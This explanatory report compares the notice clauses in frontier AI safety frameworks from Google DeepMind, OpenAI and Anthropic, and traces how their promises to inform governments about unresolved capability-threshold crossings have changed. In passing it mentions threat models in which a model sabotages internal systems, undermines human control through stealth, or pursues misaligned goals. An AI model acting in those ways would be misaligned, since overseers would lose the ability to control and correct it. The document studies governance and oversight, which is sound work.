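# Informing governments when AI developers cannot meet their own safeguards

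## What happens when a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are not ready

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities in advance and the safeguards each would require. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs far more protection than one that can only write mediocre essays. Some developers have promised to inform a government or press it to act if a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require certain reports.

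METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first one followed that September. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR found conditions for halting a model's deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting its development in eight.

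### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls these thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Under the framework, staff run tests aimed at specific threats and set an alert somewhat below the threshold, because a model may improve before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert, they study how close it is to the threshold and draw up a response plan. When a model has reached the threshold itself, they write a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the remaining risk of severe harm is acceptable. A governance body inside the company then accepts or rejects the safety case.

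There are two broad kinds of safeguards. Some limit what people can get out of a model or what the model can do on its own, by training it to refuse, monitoring its use, or closing accounts. Others protect the weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without monitoring and remove its refusals. RAND (2024), an American research organization, defined five levels of security against such theft.

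| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount over 100 a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, a handful in number |

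SL4 requires much more than SL3. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes isolated storage for the weights, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security. RAND expected these measures to make researchers' work considerably slower and less convenient. SL5 requires eight layers. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about these upper levels. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top state.

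When a safeguard has to be ready depends on what the developer is doing with the model. During training, the weights are on the company's servers, so a spy can steal them even if no outsider knows the model exists. Once employees use the model to write code or run experiments, an insider could also misuse it, or the model could sabotage the systems it works on. Public release gives customers access, and some of them may be malicious. In the OpenAI framework that METR excerpts, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if no release is planned. Google generally requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research, it also requires them for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. Its security condition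 covers both development and deployment.

### What a developer can do when the safeguards are missing

An unresolved threshold crossing occurs when a model has reached a capability threshold but the required safeguards are not in place and cannot be added soon. The developer then has roughly five options, which it can combine.

The developer can stop work on the model. Microsoft's framework commits the company to pause development and deployment when it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, restricts release if deployment safeguards fall short and pauses work on further capabilities if security falls short.

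The developer can use interim measures. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that METR excerpts, the company could block some of a model's answers, substitute a weaker model in one domain, or move the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. If these measures proved inadequate, Anthropic committed to withdrawing the model or, for security problems, deleting the weights.

A company whose safeguards are not ready can lower the requirement. Google recommends a security level for each threshold but allows itself to proceed without it if it judges its security adequate, so it can relax the standard in a given case without rewriting its policy. A company can also change the policy itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's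 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic's reason for the change also supports a different course, proceeding because rivals pose the same risk. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on marginal risk, the risk one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Google similarly allows that security may be adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to comparable models. When Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk in a high-risk situation, it requires itself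 to compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. Even so, the argument works badly when several developers use it at once, because each can show that its own share of the danger is small while the total stays the same.

Finally, the developer can ask a government for help. Asking does not by itself protect the weights, so the developer still has to choose among the other options while it waits for an answer.

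### The Seoul commitments

Many of these frameworks share a promise made in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks by then, and Google had published its first one four days earlier. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text archived in AGORA, requires each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. If mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds, the signatories commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government repeated that promise nearly word for word when it announced the agreement.

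The text's provisions on governments are softer. Companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including, "as appropriate", their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. They should also share details too sensitive to publish with these actors, again as appropriate, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. A signatory could read the provision on sharing as covering an unresolved threshold crossing, but it specifies no trigger, deadline or office to receive the information. Under the 2024 text, a company that could not resolve a crossing was to stop, whether or not any government was involved.

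That answer was voluntary, and the companies reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. At the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Until governments settle on such thresholds, each company decides for itself what counts as crossing one.

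### Four ways of involving a government

"Involving the government" can describe four quite different acts, and it matters which one a company has promised.

A developer that informs a government shares facts with it but still decides for itself what to do, and does not have to wait for a reply. Google's promise to share information about certain unmitigated risks is an example.

A developer that consults a government asks for the government's view before deciding. Google says it may engage governments to inform its development and deployment practices. Consultation is useful only while the decision is still open, so in practice the developer has to wait to decide until officials have had time to answer.

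A developer that petitions a government asks for rules, usually ones that would also cover its competitors. Anthropic's commitment to report its efforts to encourage "appropriate regulatory action" concerns this kind of petitioning. A company can petition for years without telling officials anything about a particular model, and a legislature may take years to respond.

Letting a government decide goes much further, because the developer accepts the government's yes or no and acts on it. Anthropic recommends something close to this. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough, perhaps through national regulation. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final determination. At OpenAI, the chief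 executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, including decisions to accept any remaining risk.

A notice clause is a framework provision in which a developer promises to inform, consult or petition a government about risk. No such clause lets the government decide whether the developer may go ahead with the model. That would require a law or a binding agreement, probably with a waiting period for the government to consider the notice, during which the developer must not train, use or release the model.

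### A hypothetical case

Suppose Developer A finishes training a model and finds in internal tests that the model can do the work of the company's research staff. Developer A's framework calls for security that would withstand a leading state's hackers, which means at least SL4 on RAND's scale. Its current security would stop a criminal gang, and its engineers estimate that they need two years to reach that level. Two rivals, Developers B and C, are about six months behind.

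The threshold comes almost directly from existing frameworks. Google's threshold covers a model that can fully automate, at roughly comparable cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, and Google recommends SL4 for it. Anthropic's covers models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, and Anthropic recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with" SL4. The two years are also plausible. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a set of security controls for AI data centers first issued in March 2026, is meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It focuses on the buildings, hardware and staff that developers must plan years ahead. SL5 is a higher level than SL4, but it requires the same kind of work.

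Developer A would still have a problem if it kept the model from the public, because a state's hackers can steal the weights from its servers. Google says it fears that, at this threshold, an actor with enough computing power could use such a model to reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time. If Developer A stops work for two years, B and C will reach the same point after six months and have eighteen months to move ahead, with security that may be no better. If Developer A continues, a foreign intelligence service has two years to try to steal the model. A government that wants to step in has about six months before it would have to deal with three companies instead of one.

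### The argument for leaving it to governments

Developer A has an obvious reason to look to a government. It cannot order its rivals to stop, and a government might be able to. Google says much the same in its own framework, where it notes that certain mitigations protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. From there it is a short step to the view that a developer can leave an unresolved threshold crossing to governments. For that conclusion to hold, five things have to be true:

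1. The developer recognises the crossing and sends a notice.
2. The notice comes early and contains enough information.
3. The recipient has legal power to act.
4. Officials can judge the notice and respond in time.
5. The response binds the developer and its rivals.

The argument holds only if all five steps hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. The steps are not really independent, since a law that compels a notice might also give the recipient powers, but the whole argument can still be unlikely even when each step is likely.

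Even recognizing that a model has crossed a threshold can be difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Google also warns that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The people making these judgments work for the company that would be worse off if the model had crossed the threshold. Developer A's staff could disagree for months about whether the model does their work or only speeds it up, and the company would send no notice in the meantime.

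An early notice is harder to write because the developer knows less. If Developer A notifies officials when the model first triggers an alert, they get more time but weaker evidence. If it waits for a finished assessment, the model may already be running experiments inside the company.

How officials could usefully act on the notice also depends on the remedy. They might order Developer A to stop, or they might help it close the gap sooner. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was also the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort of this sort. Help with security would shorten the two years, but it would not restrain B or C unless they received the same help and the same obligations. A government's reach over the rivals may depend on where they are. The companies that signed in Seoul have their headquarters in several countries, including China, and a notice to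 a home government reaches only one of those countries.

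## What Google DeepMind and other developers promise to tell governments

Google's promise to tell governments about dangerous models takes up part of one page near the end of its framework, in Section 5.2. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was the latest version on Google DeepMind's public list in late July. If Google assesses that a model has reached a threshold "that poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to give "appropriate government authorities" relevant information, provided that doing so "will facilitate safety of frontier AI". Nearly every phrase leaves a decision to Google, and officials hear nothing unless Google decides each point in favor of telling them.

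### What each condition does

The words "if we assess" mean that only Google's own finding can trigger the process. An outside tester who thinks the model is dangerous cannot start it, and neither can an official who has heard rumors. The timing also depends on Google, which carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company and repeats it when a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier reasoning. In version 1, Google aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines a model's size, data, algorithms and computing power. Version 3.1 has no such schedule, so a model that never leaves the company has no fixed date for the assessment that could lead to a notice.

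The notice clause applies to only five thresholds. They cover serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, a substantial acceleration of AI research, and the full automation of a research team's work. In version 3.1 Google also introduced a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that it considers significant but not severe. The notice clause does not cover this tier. One of the lower levels describes a model so stealthy, and so aware of its situation, that without more safeguards Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google promises to reassess the risk from such a model periodically, but does not promise to tell a government that the model exists.

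Google does not define "unmitigated". The word could strictly mean a risk that no safeguard reduces at all, or more loosely one that safeguards don't reduce enough. The strict reading would make the clause almost useless, because a large company nearly always has some safeguards in place. Developer A, whose security would stop a criminal gang but not a state's hackers, would send a notice only under the looser reading.

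The phrase "overall public safety" is also a problem. It fits a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, but it fits a model that automates AI research less well. Google describes the danger from the second kind of model as indirect, because it may reduce society's ability to manage other risks from AI. A company reluctant to send a notice could argue that such a model won't hurt anyone until someone uses it to build something more dangerous.

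Even when all of these conditions are met, Google only "aims" to share information. It makes firmer commitments elsewhere in the framework, such as that it "will assess" how close a model is to a threshold once the model sets off an alert. Section 5.2 sets no deadline, and Google could fail to send a notice without breaking a commitment. The section also doesn't name a country or agency. That flexibility is useful because warnings about a pathogen and about attacks on power grids belong in different offices. But since no office is expecting a notice, none would know if one failed to arrive.

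Finally, Google has to predict what officials would do with the information. If Google expects them to leak it, or to do nothing because they lack the powers or the staff, it can reasonably conclude that sharing would not help safety. The concern is real, since an agency with poor computer security that held the details of a model's weapons knowledge would become a target. But the condition also gives Google less reason to inform less capable governments, and a government that never receives such information has little chance to become more capable.

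### What a notice would contain

Google names three kinds of information that a notice may include:

- model information, meaning the characteristics that bear on the risk;
- evaluation results, such as how staff designed the tests, what they found and how robust the findings are;
- mitigation plans, with an account of how Google expects them to reduce the risk.

All of this is subject to adequate confidentiality and security measures, and to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". Even if Google decides to send a notice, it can therefore leave out most of the details.

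The list leaves out facts that officials dealing with Developer A would need: how well the company protects the weights today, whether its staff already use the model for research, and how far behind the rivals are. The mitigation plan might reveal the two-year gap in security. Google does not rule out sharing the rest, but nothing in the clause would prompt it to.

### How the clause changed between versions

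The first version, in May 2024, contained no promise to governments. In a list of future work, Google wrote that it was exploring internal policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when, for example, a model met an evaluation threshold. In some cases, it would also have shared its mitigation plans and their results. This idea was vaguer about recipients than the present clause, but it would have produced earlier notices, because Google designed the thresholds to give warning before a model became dangerous and did not limit the alerts to risks it had failed to mitigate.

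The clause first appeared in version 2, in February 2025. In that version, Google aimed to share information where this would facilitate "the development of safe AI". Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, gave the clause as an example of working "collaboratively with partners across society". That suggests the company saw a notice as cooperation rather than a request for permission.

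In version 3, from September 2025, Google changed the purpose to "safety of frontier AI" and the promised "information" to "relevant information". It did not explain either edit. The new purpose looks somewhat broader, since a notice that led a government to order a halt or prepare hospitals for an attack might well serve safety but would do little for the development of safe AI. The word "relevant", if it has any effect, narrows the promise by making explicit that Google can select what to send. Google left the clause unchanged in version 3.1.

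Google also weakened the framework's promise to put work on hold, and this change probably matters more. In version 1, Google wrote that if a model reached an evaluation threshold before the safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else add protocols to keep the model from becoming dangerous without protection. In version 2, where it first promised to inform governments, Google wrote that its response "may involve" such a hold. Versions 3 and 3.1 don't mention putting work on hold. Google became firmer on one point in version 3, dropping a warning that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

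Version 3.1 can still imply a halt, because Google has to find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model that has crossed a threshold, and has to find its security adequate before it develops the model further. These rules for accepting risk, in section 1.3.5, also largely determine whether Google sends a notice, because a risk that Google has accepted is hard to call unmitigated.

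### Three cases in which officials might expect a notice

If a model crosses Google's cyberattack threshold but Google uses it only inside the company, the misuse safeguards need not be ready. No outsider has access, and Google reasons that its ordinary controls on staff, including background checks and access restrictions, already deal with misuse by insiders. The weights still need protection, for which Google recommends "Security Level 2+". This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. If Google has that level in place, it deems the risk acceptable and would not send a notice.

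That seems reasonable for criminals, but it is harder to defend when the thief is a state. Google concedes that well-resourced state actors might be interested in such a model, but judges that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because defenders could also automate their work and society could adapt after a theft. A government might judge this differently, since it would have to deal with a foreign intelligence service that had stolen the model. But it could not raise the point with Google, because it would not know that the model existed.

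A notice would be somewhat more likely for a model that accelerates or automates AI research. Google's rules bar high-risk internal uses, such as having the model do AI research or build the company's security infrastructure, without the required safeguards.

In the second case, Google wants to release a model that crosses its threshold for biological weapons, and a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Google may take the rival's model into account, on the grounds that anyone who wants dangerous help can already get it there. To use invented numbers, suppose the rival's release raised the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 3%, and Google's release would raise it to 3.1%. Google can treat the extra 0.1 percentage points as the risk from its own model, accept it and go ahead, but a government would care about the whole 3.1%.

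Section 5.2 does not specify which of these figures is the risk that the model "poses". Google's rules for accepting risk allow it to count the smaller one, so it would probably send no notice. This is unfortunate because Google, having compared the two models to reach its conclusion, would be one of the few organizations able to tell officials that a model at the threshold was already publicly available with poor safeguards.

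Developer A could reason similarly about security if it followed Google's rules, under which matching its rivals can be enough. When Developers B and C reach the same threshold six months after Developer A crossed it, Developer A could argue that its security is now adequate because theirs is no better. All three companies would then have a model that a state could steal, and none would have a reason under these rules to tell a government.

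OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires more openness about responding to a rival's weak safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own requirements in response, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Officials would find out at the same time as the public.

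In the third case, the staff disagree. Some of Google's testers think a model can fully automate the work of a research team, and others think it only speeds the work up. Google sends no notice while the dispute is open, because it has not yet concluded that the model reached the threshold. It is hard for outsiders to predict how the dispute would end. In version 2, Google named three internal councils that might review its response to an alert. In version 3.1, it describes its governance in a single paragraph that mentions clear responsibilities and escalation procedures but names no body. A staff member of GovAI, which researches AI governance, criticized this paragraph in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The critic generally thought the new version was an improvement, but objected that Google did not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams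 disagree.

A company can settle such disputes in advance by choosing a default. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Google has no equivalent default for the five thresholds that can lead to a notice, and an alert by itself does not trigger section 5.2.

If Google cannot make a model safe enough to release, it normally keeps the model inside the company, where its rules do not require most misuse safeguards. A notice is therefore likely in only a few situations, mainly when Google admits that it cannot protect a model's weights or when it learns after release that a model is more dangerous than it had thought. Officials could help in both cases, by assisting with security or warning likely targets. Google can still tell a government more than the clause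 requires, and legal reporting duties apply regardless of what its framework omits.

### What OpenAI promises instead

METR's list of companies with frameworks also includes Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. In an earlier edition of its comparison, METR (2025) found that the newer frameworks kept the components it had first identified at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Despite this shared structure, each company can decide what part governments should play. Microsoft, for example, promises to pause whether or not officials respond, and OpenAI also relies mainly on stopping.

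The main text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not promise to tell a government about an unresolved threshold crossing. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards, the framework requires it to "halt further development". OpenAI considers feedback from the US government, among others, when it decides which dangers to track. For nuclear and radiological weapons, where much of the knowledge is classified, the framework lists consulting US government actors about stronger safeguards as a potential response. OpenAI also promises to publish test results and its reasoning for major deployments, but officials would not learn from this about a model that OpenAI has decided not to deploy.

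OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If Developer A's model met that definition, OpenAI's rules would require Developer A to stop but not to inform a government. Under Google's rules, Developer A might be allowed to continue, and it would aim to inform a government if all the conditions in section 5.2 held.

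OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, provides for reports to authorities. After an incident, OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report and whether other outreach is advisable, including under voluntary commitments. A model reaching a threshold would not ordinarily start this process unless there was also a theft, an injury or a loss of control. The framework applies mainly to OpenAI's released models, and to internal ones only in some cases.

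| Framework | Trigger | Verb | Recipient | Content | Does work stop meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Google assesses that a model at one of five thresholds poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | "Aim" to share | "Appropriate government authorities" | May include model information, evaluation results and mitigation plans | Not because of the notice; Google must separately find the risk acceptable before release and its security adequate before further development |
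| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No notice clause in the main text | None | None | None | Yes at the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | An incident that OpenAI determines it must report | "Will" gather information for a report | "Appropriate authorities" | Relevant information from the investigation and remediation | OpenAI does not deploy a model while the remaining risk is too high |

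### The Astra case

In August 2026, OpenAI came close to the situation these clauses address. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and promised that it "will work with relevant government agencies" and some AI safety organizations to test the model.

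Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to Astra and partly to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some training and testing of Astra went ahead under the new controls, but a significant number of other tasks stayed paused.

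OpenAI thus slowed down considerably but did not stop. It is debatable whether this satisfied its Preparedness Framework, which calls for a halt once a model has reached the Critical level, because OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in the August 18 post it was still promising to do so.

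OpenAI's promise to work with agencies is firmer than Google's aim to share, but it concerns testing, and OpenAI did not commit to waiting for the results. The company did not name an agency in either post or disclose whether it had told any government before it told the public. Telling everyone at once gives every government the news on the same day and prevents the company from picking a single friendly recipient. But hackers also learn who has a model worth stealing, so the company has good reason to keep the announcement vague. An official who read the August 7 post would have learned that a dangerous model might exist, but not how it had scored on any test or when the stricter security would be finished.

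## How Anthropic's promises to the US government changed

In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a firmer clause on notifying the US government than Google has ever had. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the clause, along with its unconditional promise not to go ahead with a model whose safeguards were not ready. It still publishes risk reports, and in some cases they must describe its lobbying. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, and versions 1.0, 2.2 and 3.0 show most of what changed for governments. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.

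### The first version

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which paired dangerous capabilities with safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, a commitment that did not depend on any government action.

Version 1.0 made an exception for an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe looked imminent. In that case, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governmental authorities. This promise to consult covered a much rarer situation than Developer A's. Having two ordinary competitors six months behind is not such an emergency, so Developer A would have had to pause under version 1.0.

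### Notice, restrictions and lobbying in version 2.2

By May 14, 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect, an ASL had become a set of safeguards. The ASL-2 Standard, which then applied to all the company's models, includes security that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers. The ASL-3 Standard adds protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by criminal gangs, terrorist groups and most other attackers without a state's resources. A model needs the ASL-3 Standard if, for example, it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon.

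In a single sentence in section 7.2, Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2. This clause left the company much less to decide than Google's does, because Anthropic only had to find that a model needed better safeguards. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. A dispute among staff, which could delay a notice from Google for months, would therefore have been a reason for Anthropic to send one.

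Anthropic also expected that it would "likely" share a model's test results with a US government entity if it did not release the model but kept training it or deployed it only to a limited group. Google's clause can also cover an unreleased model, but only if Google decides that all of the clause's conditions hold.

Even so, an official would not have learned much from the notice. Anthropic did not specify which agency it would notify, by when, or what the notice would contain. The trigger was also poorly suited to identifying models that had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, because it depended only on whether a model needed them. Anthropic would have sent the same notice whether its ASL-3 measures were finished or two years away. Once every new frontier model needed ASL-3, the notices would have become routine. A model that needed the much stronger ASL-4 security, which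 would protect against theft by states, would have triggered the same clause as one that needed ASL-3.

Later that month Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4, and the clause began to apply. The policy did not require anyone to publish the notice, so outsiders could learn whether Anthropic had complied only from the company, the agency, or the outside review of its procedures that Anthropic promised to commission about once a year. Anthropic had reported its own lapses before, disclosing in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

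In Section 6.2, Anthropic promised to use interim measures, and to withdraw the model or delete its weights if those measures failed. It also promised to pause the training of any model of comparable or greater ability until ASL-3 security was in place. A lack of safeguards against misuse would not have stopped training, because Anthropic considered the security half of the standard sufficient for training. None of these steps depended on a reply from the government.

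Changing the standard was an easier way to avoid having to notify the government. In version 2.2, shortly before it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's refusals, and that the few employees able to steal the weights hardly affected it. This may well be right, and the company recorded the change publicly. But a developer that narrows a requirement just before having to meet it may no longer have an unresolved crossing, and the notice clause did not oblige Anthropic to tell officials about such a change.

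Footnote 17 contained a third kind of promise. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world, because doing so would add little to the danger. If it lowered them, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation.

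These promises would have had very different effects on Developer A. Under the notice clause, it would have told a US agency about its model as soon as it concluded that ASL-2 was not enough. It would also have had to stop, whatever the agency thought, because it lacked the necessary safeguards. But if Developer B had been about to reach the same threshold with poor security, Developer A could have used the footnote to lower its own requirements and continue, as long as it lobbied for regulation. An official who receives a notice learns about a particular model and may be able to act within weeks. Lobbying only informs officials of the law a company would like, and the company can keep a promise to lobby without achieving anything.

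### What version 3 kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. Its governance section lists seven commitments, such as keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and letting staff report violations anonymously. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight, because the company has since added regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither list includes notifying a government. Anthropic still has legal duties to report under laws such as SB 53, which it addresses in separate documents, but it no longer voluntarily promises to notify a government.

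Officials can now learn about Anthropic's models from Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. The reports must contain far more than a notice under version 2.2 did. Anthropic must assess how much risk remains after its safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed any of its thresholds, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks from sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days rather than wait for the next report. Under these rules, officials would hear about Developer A's model fairly soon.

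Anthropic may redact a report to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally restricted information. A two-year gap in security is an obvious thing to redact, because an intelligence service that wants to steal the model would also want to know about it. Under version 2.2, a US agency would probably have received details of an unreleased model's test results privately. Under version 3.4, the outsiders who can see a nearly unredacted report are independent reviewers chosen by Anthropic with the Trust's approval. A full review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, although the Trust can also request one. The reviewers can publish their concerns, but the policy does not provide for sending the full report to a government agency.

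Anthropic has also narrowed its duty to report on internal models. In version 3.0, the 30-day deadline applied to any internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, at any of the policy's thresholds. In version 3.4, it applies only to risks from automated research and from misaligned models, which might pursue harmful goals of their own. An internal model whose only new risk is helping someone design a biological weapon no longer triggers the deadline. Outsiders are less likely to misuse a model while it is internal, but they could still do so if they stole its weights.

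It has also become harder to tell when a company has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has revised its definition twice since version 3.0, and in version 3.4 it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company crosses it if its model could replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost, as Developer A's model can, or if AI causes progress to accelerate dramatically. Anthropic now specifies that the second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Officials might still want to know about such a company, since its progress could jump if the other factors eased.

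One promise to inform officials directly remains. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen, recommend how to detect and respond to them early, and share this with policymakers. This information about threats could help a health agency prepare, but Anthropic could share all of it without revealing that one of its models had crossed the threshold or lacked the right safeguards.

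Footnote 17 required Anthropic to invest significantly in making its case to the US government. When Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, version 3 only requires it to report what lobbying it has done. A company that had done very little could comply by saying so, though this would be embarrassing.

Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations. If it has developed or is about to develop a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon cross the threshold have good safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. Developer A is in neither situation, because its rivals are close behind and their security may be no better. A government is most likely to be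 useful in Developer A's case, since a company that is far ahead can wait and a company with careful rivals can copy them.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the US government | Required if a model needs more than ASL-2 | None | None |
| Unreleased models | Anthropic would "likely" share test results with a US government entity | Public analysis within 30 days if risks significantly exceed those of public models | Same deadline, but only for misalignment and automated research |
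| Lobbying | Significant investment if Anthropic lowers its safeguards because of a rival | Description of its efforts if it relies partly on marginal risk | Same as version 3.0 |
| Missing safeguards | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights; no training of comparable models without ASL-3 security | Delay in two competitive situations | Same, and Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |

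### The argument against promising to stop alone

Anthropic presents the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. Its claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe depends on three premises: that society should care about the total risk from all developers, that rivals would continue without strong safeguards, and that the world loses something when a careful developer drops out. Anthropic concludes that any promise it makes to pause must depend on what its rivals do.

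The premise about total risk seems right, since an attack does the same damage whichever company's model helped with it. Whether rivals would carry on is less certain. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. But OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run the following month. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, 2026). Agreeing in public is easy, but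 rivals who say they want a slowdown might at least follow one that another company began.

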